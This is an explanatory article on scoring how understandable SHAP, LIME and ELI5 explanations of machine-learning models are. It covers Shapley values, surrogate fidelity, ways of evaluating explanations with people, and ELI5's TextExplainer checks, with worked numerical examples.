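# Scoring how easily SHAP and ELI5 explanations can be understood

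## What SHAP and ELI5 produce

SHAP and ELI5 are open-source Python packages that explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Both give numbers for how much each input mattered to a prediction. These numbers can show, for example, how far a loan applicant's income lowered a risk estimate, or whether a passenger's sex counted for more than her age in a prediction of who survived a shipwreck. Researchers have proposed several scores that bear on how easily people can understand these numbers. The scores measure different things, and some don't involve asking people at all. Judging them requires some knowledge of what the two packages show a reader.

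A machine-learning model takes in features, which are pieces of information about a case (such as age, fare paid, or whether an email contains a certain word), and returns a prediction. Some models are simple enough to read. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights describe the whole model. Other models combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of parameters. People call these black-box models because anyone can give them an input and see the prediction, but nobody can tell from the parameters how they work.

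An explanation may be local, covering one prediction (why did this applicant get a high risk estimate?), or global, covering the whole model (which features drive its predictions in general?). The two can differ, since a feature that hardly matters across thousands of applicants may determine the prediction for one of them.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a feature attribution method that gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among players who had brought in different amounts. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the prediction as the proceeds.

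Suppose a model outputs 10 with neither of two features, 20 with feature A alone, 14 with feature B alone, and 30 with both. The Shapley formula divides the rise of 20 between the features by averaging what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. A raises the output from 10 to 20 when it comes first and from 14 to 30 when it comes second, so its share is the average of 10 and 16, which is 13. B adds 4 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so its share is 7. Each share is 3 more than the feature adds alone, because the formula gives each feature half of the 6 that appears only when both are present.

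For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $S is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, it is always one half.

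Lundberg and Lee justify this average by showing that, among explanations that assign one number to each feature and add them up, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions plus the baseline must equal the prediction (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall (consistency). These conditions are about dividing the prediction fairly among the features, and none of them concerns whether a reader can understand the explanation.

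Most models need a value for every feature, so they can't directly make a prediction "with only the features in $S$". SHAP therefore takes $f(S)$ to be the average prediction over the values that the absent features might have, given the values of those present. When $S$ is empty, this is the average prediction overall, which SHAP uses as its base value. To make the computation manageable, many versions assume that the features vary independently of one another and fill in the missing values from other people's records. The average can then include predictions for unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of employment.

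A SHAP value is always relative to a comparison group. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula simplifies to the weight times the feature's value minus its average, $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. If the model adds 2 points per year of age and the average age is 40, a 45-year-old gets +10 for age and a 35-year-old gets −10, although the weight is the same for both.

Lundberg and Lee ran a small test of whether people divide credit as the formula does. They described a sickness score to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk: 2 if a patient has both fever and cough, 5 if the patient has only one of them, and 0 otherwise. The workers then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom +1, the average of +5 when it is counted first and −3 when it is counted second. In this task and a similar one about prize money, with 30 and 52 participants,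 the most common human answers agreed with SHAP far better than with competing methods. This is some evidence that people divide credit as Shapley did, but not that they can use the result. A reader who sees +1 beside "cough" could easily conclude that curing the cough would lower the score, but it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

### LIME and other surrogate models

Another way to explain a black-box model is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the black-box model on a whole dataset, then trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree, on its predictions instead of the true outcomes. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces those predictions. If the tree and the black-box model agree on 920 of 1,000 loan applications, fidelity is 92 per cent. The Surrogacy Efficacy Score is a measure of this sort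 that uses a tree of depth three as the surrogate. Fidelity doesn't measure accuracy, so a surrogate that reproduces all of a bad model's predictions, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

A local surrogate is easier to build because it only has to match the black-box model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. Each copy gets a weight, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as its distance $D$ from the original document grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. LIME then selects at most $K$ words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving closer copies more weight. The linear model's weights for the selected words are the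 explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was 94 per cent accurate on posts held back from training. The explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The example makes a strong case for this type of explanation because readers could quickly see the problem from a short list of words, but not from the accuracy figure.

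The list is short because Ribeiro and colleagues cap it at $K$ words. They argue that nobody can interpret a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even though each weight can be inspected. They suggest that $K$ could be as large as a user can handle, but they keep it constant and leave other values to later work. If the black-box model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will match it faithfully. An analyst can check how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, and ELI5 computes measures of this fit for its text explanations.

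SHAP needs a shortcut of the same sort. The number of feature groups in Shapley's formula doubles with each added feature, and twenty features already make more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the SHAP values together by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, to the outputs for a sample of groups. The difference lies in the weights. For a group in which $|z'|$ of the $M$ features are present, Kernel SHAP uses

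$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Groups with almost no features or almost all of them get the most weight. The empty and full groups get infinite weight, so the fitted model must exactly match the base value for the empty group and the actual prediction for the full group.

The example with outputs of 10, 20, 14 and 30 shows why this works. The two shares must sum to 20 while staying as close as possible to what A and B add alone, which is 10 and 4. Those sum to only 14, so the closest fit splits the missing 6 evenly and gives 13 and 7 again. LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb and do not generally lead to the Shapley values, so the two methods can give the same feature quite different numbers for the same prediction.

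### Reading a SHAP plot

The SHAP package can plot its values in several ways. One is the *waterfall plot*, which explains a single prediction. The example in its documentation uses a model that predicts whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year in the 1990s. The plot starts at the bottom from the model's average output, and each row above adds one feature. The row shows the feature's name, the person's value for it in grey, and a bar that is red if the feature pushed the output up and blue if it pushed it down. The top bar ends at the model's output for that person. By default the plot has ten rows, one of which combines the least important features.

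For classifiers built with XGBoost, a widely used package that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, the bars are in log-odds by default, which is easy to miss. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A bar of +1 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. A reader therefore cannot convert a bar into percentage points without first working out the prediction from the other bars.

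In the example from SHAP's documentation, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply reduces the person's predicted chance of a high income. This looks backwards, and the waterfall plot can't explain it because it covers one person at one value and doesn't show what a larger or smaller gain would have done. A scatter plot of the SHAP values for capital gain across many people shows that, in this model, a small gain lowers the predicted chance of a high income more than no gain does. The reason is unclear, and the documentation suggests examining the data more closely and training the model more carefully.

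Partial dependence plots also show how predictions change as a feature changes. The analyst sets one feature to the same value in every record, say age to 30, averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 31, 32 and so on, and draws the averages as a curve. A waterfall plot doesn't show this change, but the curve shows it only on average. If a higher age raises the prediction for half the people and lowers it equally for the other half, the curve is flat and age looks irrelevant. Like SHAP, the method can also create unrealistic combinations of feature values, because it sets everybody's age to 30 and leaves the rest of their records unchanged.

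To rank features for the whole model, SHAP's *bar plot* ignores the signs of the SHAP values and averages their sizes over many cases. Otherwise, a feature that adds 5 to the prediction in half the cases and subtracts 5 in the rest would average to zero. The bar therefore shows how much a feature affects predictions, but not whether it raises or lowers them. The *beeswarm plot*, described in the package's documentation, shows more detail. Each case is a dot in every feature's row, placed left or right by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's own value. A reader can then see, for instance, that the dots for young people lie on the low-income side.

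Both plots order the features by the same average, so a feature with a small effect on everyone can rank above one with a large effect on a few people. For example, a feature that shifts one person in a hundred by 50 points averages 0.5 and ranks below a feature that shifts everyone by 1 point. The package can sort by the largest single effect instead, which may reverse the order.

### The ELI5 library

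ELI5 is a library rather than a single explanation method. It is named after the internet phrase "explain like I'm five" and is unrelated to the question-answering dataset of the same name. According to ELI5's *Overview*, users call `show_weights` to inspect a whole model and `show_prediction` to inspect a single prediction. `show_weights` lists the weights of a linear model or the feature importances of an ensemble of decision trees, while `show_prediction` usually lists feature contributions to the prediction. For models without built-in support, ELI5's *Inspecting Black-Box Estimators* recommends permutation importance for the whole model and LIME for a single prediction. The library's TextExplainer applies LIME to any text classifier. Because these outputs differ, a claim that ELI5 explanations are easy to understand means little unless it specifies the kind of explanation.

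Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among the records. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, from the documentation of the standard Python library for machine learning, gives the procedure. Measure the model's score $s$ on a dataset; shuffle column $j$ and measure the score again; repeat this $K$ times; then compute

$$i_j=s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

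If accuracy is 0.90 before the shuffling and averages 0.82 after it, the feature's importance is 0.08. One could instead delete the feature and retrain the model, but ELI5's *Permutation Importance* explains that this takes more computing and shows what matters in the dataset rather than to this particular model. The known weakness is that when correlated features hold the same information, shuffling any one of them may barely lower accuracy, so all of them can look unimportant. An analyst who drops every feature below a threshold may then lose that information altogether.

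ELI5's changelog lists no releases for almost three years after May 2022, then two in March and April 2025. The first of these added support for current versions of Python and scikit-learn. The newest release listed, 0.16.0, is dated April 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025. It supports explanations of image classifiers in current versions of the neural network packages Keras and TensorFlow, although the *Overview* still lists only the long-superseded TensorFlow 1 as compatible.

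ELI5's April 2025 release added a display for large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It colours likely tokens green and unlikely ones red. In the example from ELI5's *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, OpenAI's GPT-4o fills in a lamp's material, colour and price from a description. "Metal", which the description mentions, gets a high probability. The price, which the description omits, gets a much lower one, and further runs return different prices. But when the prompt asks for an analysis of the price first, the final figure gets a very high probability because the model has already settled on it in the analysis. The tutorial warns that this does not reflect the model's real confidence. The display gives probabilities only for the words of the answer, not those of the prompt, so it is not a feature attribution.

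### Reading an ELI5 table

Most comparisons between ELI5 and SHAP concern ELI5's feature tables. ELI5's *Explaining XGBoost predictions on the Titanic dataset* trains a model on the records of 891 passengers to predict who survived, with about 82 per cent accuracy. The table for the whole model lists being female first (0.4278), followed by travelling third class (0.1949) and boarding at Southampton (0.0665). These numbers have no sign, so a reader can tell that third class mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted chance of survival. By default, importance is the average improvement when a tree uses the feature, but users can switch to the number of times the trees use it or to its average coverage in the trees.

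The numbers also describe one model rather than the shipwreck itself. When the tutorial adds fragments of passengers' names as features, "Mr." ranks first at 0.3138 and being female drops to 0.0294, while accuracy barely changes. Sex still mattered on the Titanic, but the model could now get much the same information from the title.

For a single passenger, a woman of 19 in third class, `show_prediction` gives a survival probability of 0.566, a score of 0.264 in log-odds, and this table:

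| Contribution | Feature | Value |
|---|---|---|
| +1.673 | Sex=female | 1 |
| +0.479 | Embarked=S | Missing |
| +0.070 | Fare | 7.879 |
| −0.004 | Cabin= (no cabin on record) | 1 |
| −0.006 | Parch (parents and children aboard) | 0 |
| −0.009 | Pclass=2 (second class) | Missing |
| −0.009 | Ticket=1601 (one particular ticket number) | Missing |
| −0.012 | Embarked=C (Cherbourg) | Missing |
| −0.071 | SibSp (siblings and spouses aboard) | 0 |
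| −0.073 | Pclass=1 (first class) | Missing |
| −0.147 | Age | 19 |
| −0.528 | BIAS (the starting value) | 1 |
| −1.100 | Pclass=3 (third class) | 1 |

As with SHAP, the rows add up to the score, apart from rounding, but ELI5 calculates them differently. It follows the passenger's path down each tree and credits each change in the score to the feature tested at that point. It therefore uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. In the example with outputs of 10, 20, 14 and 30, a tree that tests A first would give 10 to each feature, and a tree that tests B first would give 16 to A and 4 to B. SHAP averages over both orders and gives 13 to A and 7 to B. All three divisions sum to 20, so a reader can't tell from the total which method was used.

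In the second row, "Embarked=S" with the value "Missing" means that the passenger did not board at Southampton, which raised the model's score for her. Rows about things that are not the case are hard to read, so the tutorial shows how to hide them. The shorter table is simpler, but its eight remaining rows add up to −0.113, which would mean a survival probability of about 47 per cent and the opposite prediction, while the heading still gives a probability of 0.566.

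## What it means to say that something is easily explained

"Easily explained" can describe a model, an explanation of the model, the way a screen presents that explanation, or how well a particular reader understands it. A model is easy to understand if a person can read all of it, an explanation if it contains little, and a presentation if readers can find the numbers and know their units. Even then, an explanation that one reader understands immediately may be useless to another.

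A reader can draw the wrong conclusion even when the model is simple, the explanation short and the presentation clear. For example, Lundberg and Lee's sickness score is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough but 5 for a patient with only one of them. SHAP explains the 2 as +1 for each symptom. A designer could present this explanation as two equal red bars, or as the sentence "fever and cough each raised the score by 1". The sentence is easier to read than the bars, but it makes it more tempting to conclude that curing the cough would lower the score, when it would actually raise it to 5. A statistician who knows that SHAP averages over orderings will not make this mistake, but a nurse might.

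A neural network with a million parameters could replace the model and give the same outputs for the same patients. Nobody could understand the network by reading its parameters, but its SHAP explanation would still be +1 and +1, because SHAP uses only a model's outputs. A score based on the explanation alone would be the same for both models, so it couldn't show which one is simple.

Researchers often leave it unclear what they mean when they call something easily explained. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a spring 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany about evaluating explanations. One speaker, Timo Speith, had found that 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for judging explainable AI, many of which overlapped or had several names. He suggested that evaluators pay more attention to whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation,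 the output or the model.

### Asking people, testing people and computing a score

Researchers have three ways to measure how easily an explanation is understood. They can ask people how well they understand it, test what people can do with it, or compute a number without involving anyone.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, laid much of the groundwork for asking users about explanations and testing their understanding. They hold that explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that it depends on what users need, what they already know and what they want to do. They hypothesize that a good explanation satisfies users, that satisfied users form a better mental model (their own picture of how the system works), and that a better mental model lets them perform well and rely on the system when they should. Because any of these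 steps could fail, they propose a separate measure for each.

Hoffman and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure satisfaction. After working with a system, users rate how much they agree with statements such as that they understand the explanation, that it has enough detail, and that it tells them how to use the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, which is close to what other researchers call perceived understanding. They distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge from a checklist without considering a particular user. A clear and precise explanation can pass the checklist and still leave users dissatisfied, for instance because it answers a question they didn't have.

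The evidence for the questionnaire is modest. Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers working with DARPA, the US defence research agency, judged whether each statement belonged in the questionnaire. Eight volunteers then used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This gap was large but only marginally significant because there were so few raters. The bad explanations were also sparse and contained errors. The test suggests that people can tell a decent explanation from a poor one, but it doesn't show that their ratings reflect how much they have understood.

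People may understand an explanation less well than they think they do. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overestimated how well they understood complex causal systems, a mistake that researchers can correct by asking them to explain how the system works. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people believe they understand and what they actually understand, since overconfident people may use a system too much and underconfident people too little.

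*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tasks that test people rather than just asking their opinion. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different one.

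The choice of task matters a great deal, because someone can pass one test and fail another using the same explanation. Suppose the nurse sees a patient with both symptoms, and the explanation shows a starting value of 0 and two SHAP values of +1. In forward simulation, she gets the right answer, 2, just by adding these numbers. If the researcher then asks how to lower the score, she may suggest curing the cough, which would raise it to 5.

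Hoffman and colleagues report similar mismatches from older research. People who drew better diagrams of a system did not necessarily predict its behaviour better, and people could run a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one task and asking people for their confidence and reasons with each prediction. Researchers can also record how quickly people answer, or how well they do the job the system is meant to help with.

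A test also needs a comparison group. In one of the designs in *Explainability in Focus*, nurses choose which of ten patients should get the only free intensive-care bed, first on their own and again after seeing an AI system's ranking. Only some of the nurses get an explanation with the ranking. In an optional last task, they predict the ranking for new patients. If both groups predict equally well, the explanation has not improved their predictions, even if both groups score well.

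### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, often laypeople, but gives them a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal definition of interpretability, such as the number of features in a model. The first gives the strongest evidence and requires the most resources, while the last requires the fewest.

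These levels do not match the three families exactly. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded experiments, people see two explanations and choose the better one, which records only their preference. A claim that researchers "evaluated an explanation with users" may therefore mean only that users liked it.

"Functionally-grounded", the name of the least demanding level of evaluation, has also shifted in meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, uses it for checks of how well an explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include showing that a method produces sparser models than other methods. The label can therefore refer to a score for either fidelity or brevity, although a brief explanation can be quite unfaithful.

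Many more computed scores have been proposed since. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review first released as a preprint in June 2025, found 362 publications that proposed such scores or variants of them, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. It also lists seven qualities that the scores are meant to measure. Two of them, parsimony (brevity) and plausibility (agreement with what people expect), concern how people take in an explanation. The other five are technical, and include fidelity to the model, similar explanations for similar cases, and the same explanation when the method is run again. Fidelity gets the most attention, with 18 of the 41 groups aimed directly at it.

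Parsimony is the closest of the seven to "easily explained", and researchers can measure it in many ways. For a surrogate tree, they use its depth or number of leaves. For a written explanation, they can count words, and for almost anything, they can use the file size in bytes. For a feature attribution, they count the features above some threshold or compute a concentration score, which shows whether importance lies with a few features or is spread over many.

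Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately left out evaluations with human participants, but they write that automatic scores cannot replace asking whether an explanation is accessible or helpful to people in practice. People who use the scores can easily forget this caution. Stumpf observed in a talk at Dagstuhl that many studies of explainable AI include no human evaluation.

### Why ease is hard to put a number on

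An analyst can measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the true labels, but nobody has a list of true values for how easy explanations are to understand. The most common group of scores in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, found in 119 publications, compares explanations with an answer fixed in advance, sometimes by human annotators who mark the parts of an input that they consider relevant. A score based on these marks measures only how well an explanation agrees with the annotators. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a newsgroup classifier, and the explanation named "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as signs of atheism. No annotator would pick these words, so the explanation would score very badly, even though it was useful precisely because it named them.

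A scale also needs a threshold at which a value counts as good, and people have to set it separately from the scale. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of two surgeons. A carpal tunnel surgeon may be in trouble with a success rate below 90 per cent, while a spinal surgeon who reached 90 per cent would seem extraordinary. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few scores for explanations come with a clear threshold.

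Ease also depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term *cognitive chunks* for the basic units of an explanation. A clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders, while a layperson sees two unrelated entries. If an explanation lists eight diagnoses that a neurologist recognises as one condition, a feature count gives 8 for both the neurologist and the patient, although the neurologist has much less to keep in mind. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model, and accept it more easily than a shorter one, if it confirms facts they know.

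Ease also depends on the task. A clinician at a bedside may have seconds to read an explanation of one case, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may have days. The Dagstuhl participants considered a hiring system and expected job applicants to want to know what they could change, while managers and watchdogs would want to know whether the model relied on protected characteristics such as sex. A SHAP plot suits the managers and watchdogs better than the applicants, and a single ease score for the plot would not show this difference.

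Computed scores can still be useful, but someone has to validate them. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest two uses for functionally-grounded evaluation: improving the accuracy of a kind of model that people are known to understand, and showing that a method does better on a property, such as sparsity, that is known to help people. Both assume that someone has already run experiments with people. To validate a length score, a researcher would test people on explanations of many lengths and see whether shorter ones led to better answers. The result might hold for lists of features but not for trees, or for engineers but not for patients.

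Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table to find such patterns, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helps doctors identify pneumonia in younger patients. They admit that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment. Without at least some of these results, a good score on length means only that an explanation is short, and we have to assume that short explanations are easy to understand.

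### An explanation that always names the same feature

Suppose a model decides on loans for 1,000 applicants. It rejects anyone who has missed a payment and approves the rest if they earn more than 30,000 pounds. Of the 400 applicants who have missed a payment, 300 earn more than 30,000 pounds, as do 450 of the other 600. Suppose also that software explains every decision with the single word "income".

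By most simplicity scores, this is an ideal explanation. It gives all the importance to one feature, stays the same on every run, is identical for similar applicants, and takes no time to compute. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with an explanation that finds the same concept in every input, which can be perfectly brief and stable while missing what the model does. Asking people whether they understand the explanation may not expose the problem either. A rejected applicant who reads "income" will probably feel that she understands the decision, and may only realize she doesn't if the bank rejects her again after she gets a better-paid job.

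For the 400 applicants with a missed payment, no change in income would alter the decision. Even if we generously read the explanation as the rule "approve anyone earning more than 30,000", the rule wrongly approves 300 of them, so it agrees with the model on 700 of the 1,000 decisions. An explanation that names both income and missed payments can yield a rule that agrees on all 1,000, but that explanation is twice as long, so a score for brevity ranks it lower.

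The score does not change even if "income" is replaced with "postcode", which the model doesn't use at all, because the explanation's length is still one feature. Length can be computed without running the model, so it cannot show whether the explanation has anything to do with the model. The same is true of any score that depends only on the explanation. Sometimes the score just repeats a setting, such as LIME's cap of $K$ words.

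The obvious remedy is to require fidelity too. Fidelity alone would not do, since the model's full code reproduces every decision and explains nothing to most people. But combining the two requires a rate of exchange. Suppose an analyst takes the share of decisions that a rule reproduces and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature:

$$\text{score}=\text{fidelity}-\lambda\times\text{number of features}$$

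With $\lambda=0.1$, the one-feature rule scores $0.70-0.1=0.60$ and the two-feature rule scores $1.00-0.2=0.80$, so the longer rule scores higher. With $\lambda=0.4$, they score 0.30 and 0.20, so the shorter rule scores higher. The analyst would need evidence about readers to know how much harder a second feature makes the rule to understand, and that will vary with the reader and the task. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for combining scores into one, including weighted sums, but no consensus on how to do it.

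### What to ask about a score

It helps to know which object a score measures before interpreting it. The size of a surrogate tree, for example, is a measure of the tree, not of the black-box model it approximates or of a SHAP plot of that model.

Scores also differ in what they compare that object with. Fidelity compares it with the model's predictions, accuracy with the true outcomes, and plausibility with human expectations. A length score compares it with nothing, so "postcode" could score as well as "income".

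Entropy and the Gini index can both describe how concentrated feature importance is, but as importance gathers on a few features, entropy falls and the Gini index rises. Readers therefore need to know whether a higher or lower score is better. Even then, a better score may mean only that the explanation leaves more out.

Finally, one should ask whether the explanations were tested on people. If they were, one should also ask whether participants gave opinions or answered questions with right and wrong answers, whether a comparison group did the same task without the explanation, and whether participants knew roughly as much as the explanation's intended readers.

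## How ELI5 checks its own text explanations

ELI5's TextExplainer uses LIME to explain how a classifier labelled one document, then measures how well the surrogate model behind the explanation imitates that classifier. Analysts can run this fidelity check on each explanation without labelling data or recruiting readers. According to ELI5's *Changelog*, the tool was added to the library in January 2017.

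The library's tutorial, *TextExplainer*, uses a newsgroup post about kidney stones as its example. A classifier assigns the post to one of four newsgroups, on atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine. The classifier condenses each post into 100 numbers and separates the groups with a nonlinear boundary, so nobody can directly see how much a particular word counted. It classifies 89 per cent of test posts correctly and gives this one a 0.995 probability of belonging to the medicine group.

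### From altered copies to highlighted words

TextExplainer follows LIME's usual steps and generates 5,000 altered copies of the post by default. Deleting random words can make a copy ungrammatical. One in the tutorial begins "As my kidney , isn' any can".

The surrogate has to reproduce the black-box classifier's probabilities for the four newsgroups. By default, it is a logistic regression, a linear model that converts weighted sums into probabilities. Its features are the words in the post and the pairs of adjacent words. scikit-learn's version accepts only one label per training example, not probabilities, so ELI5 repeats each copy ten times and labels the repeats in proportion to the probabilities. If the black-box classifier gives a copy a 0.7 probability of belonging to the medicine group, about seven of the ten repeats get that label.

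The explanation is the original post with words coloured by their weights in the surrogate. For the medicine group, the highlighted words add up to +5.929 and the starting value is −0.103, for a total of 5.826. The surrogate's probability is 0.996. Ribeiro and colleagues limit a LIME explanation to $K$ words, but ELI5's version 0.11.0 source code has only a note to add feature selection later. A long post can therefore have many coloured words.

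The tutorial checks the explanation by deleting "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" from the post. The black-box classifier's probability for medicine then falls from 0.995 to 0.376, and Christianity becomes the most probable group at 0.414. This shows that the six words matter together, but not how much each one matters.

### Agreement on labels and probabilities

For a more systematic check, ELI5 keeps 30 per cent of the copies out of the surrogate's training and compares the two classifiers on those. It reports two numbers. One, which it simply calls the score, is the weighted share of these copies on which both classifiers choose the same label:

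$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,[\hat y_i=y_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the black-box classifier's most probable label for copy $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the copy's cosine similarity to the original, which is $\sqrt{u}$ for a copy that keeps a share $u$ of the words. A copy with only a quarter of its words left still counts half as much as a nearly complete one, so the weights define "close to the original" loosely. Users can make the weights fall faster, but according to ELI5's *LIME* page, changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation.

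The other number is the mean Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities instead of labels. For a single copy, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the probabilities that the black-box classifier and the surrogate give to newsgroup $c$. ELI5 averages the divergences with the same weights as before. Zero means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit. (The tutorial doesn't say which classifier comes first in the formula. This order is the likely one, since one of its black-box classifiers gives probabilities of exactly 0, and the reverse order would then normally make the divergence infinite.)

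Suppose there are only two groups, and the black-box classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the surrogate gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.106-0.069=0.037$$

If the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the divergence rises to 0.226, but the score doesn't change because both classifiers still choose the same group. If one classifier gives 0.51 and 0.49 for a copy and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51, they choose different groups even though the divergence is below 0.001.

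For the kidney-stone post, the current tutorial reports a score of 0.986 and a mean divergence of 0.020, and concludes that the explanation is probably correct.

### The document-length example

The tutorial then builds a classifier that the default surrogate can't imitate. The classifier labels a text as medicine if the number of characters is odd or the text contains "medication", and as atheism otherwise. TextExplainer highlights "medication" in the kidney-stone post, but the score is only 0.791 and the divergence is 0.331. The tutorial doesn't fix the random seed here, so the numbers vary between runs. An early version of the tutorial reports 0.801 and 0.298, and *【可解释性机器学习】TextExplainer*, a rerun on a Chinese blog, reports 0.778 and 0.314.

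Every text that contains "medication" gets the medicine label, so the word is relevant. But about half the copies without it also get that label, because their length is odd. The kidney-stone post itself has an odd length, and deleting the ten letters of "medication" keeps it odd, so the label doesn't change. A reader who sees "medication" highlighted would probably expect the label to change when the word is deleted.

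The words left in a copy determine its length, so in principle the surrogate has the information it needs. But deleting a word with an odd number of letters switches the length between even and odd, so the effect of the deletion depends on which other words are missing. A linear model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each word or pair.

A rough calculation shows what score to expect. Suppose that all values of $u$, the share of words kept, are equally likely. A copy then contains "medication" with probability $u$ and has weight $\sqrt{u}$, so the copies with the word make up

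$$\frac{\int_0^1 u\sqrt{u}\,du}{\int_0^1 \sqrt{u}\,du}=\frac{2/5}{2/3}=0.6$$

of the total weight. All of these are labelled medicine, as are about half of the rest, which makes 80 per cent. A surrogate that ignored the text and always answered "medicine" would therefore score about 0.80, much the same as the one behind the explanation. The divergence is more informative. It would be about 0.50 for a surrogate that always gave medicine a probability of 0.8, and about 0.28 for one that made the best possible use of "medication". The reported 0.331 is much closer to the latter, so the surrogate did learn something about the word.

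The low score shows that something is missing but does not identify it. An analyst who suspects that length matters can test this by adding features for odd and even length and training the surrogate again. The tutorial does this with the post's final full stop removed, which makes the length even. The score rises to 1.0 and the divergence falls to 0.025. In the new explanation, the words contribute +8.590 towards medicine and the even length contributes −3.037, as expected from a rule in which "medication" overrides an even length. The hard part is suspecting length in the first place, which the tutorial calls "a big if".

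### High scores from easy copies

Users can also replace the linear surrogate. For the original newsgroup classifier, the tutorial tries a decision tree of depth two that checks only whether a copy contains "kidney" and "pain". Its score is 0.984 and its divergence is 0.038. But medicine is the most probable group at all four of the tree's endpoints, so the tree labels every copy as medicine, and its score is the weighted share of copies that the black-box classifier labels the same way.

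This makes the default surrogate's score of 0.986 much less impressive. The two figures come from different random copies, but always answering "medicine" would evidently have scored about as well. ELI5 doesn't report this baseline, and a high score means little without it. The lower divergence of 0.020 is better evidence that the default surrogate learned how the words affect the probabilities.

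Even good values on both measures can hide a wrong assumption about the classifier. The tutorial trains another newsgroup classifier on fragments of four or five characters instead of whole words. ELI5 can read this classifier's weights directly, so the correct explanation is known. The classifier gives the kidney-stone post a 0.565 probability of belonging to the medicine group. TextExplainer's results depend heavily on how it alters the copies:

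| Alteration | Score | Mean KL divergence | Surrogate's probability for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.924 | 0.020 | 0.576 |
| Deleting characters | 0.557 | 0.221 | 0.366 |
| Deleting characters, with 50,000 copies | 0.860 | 0.060 | 0.630 |
| Deleting at most three characters | 0.999 | 0.710 | 0.958 |

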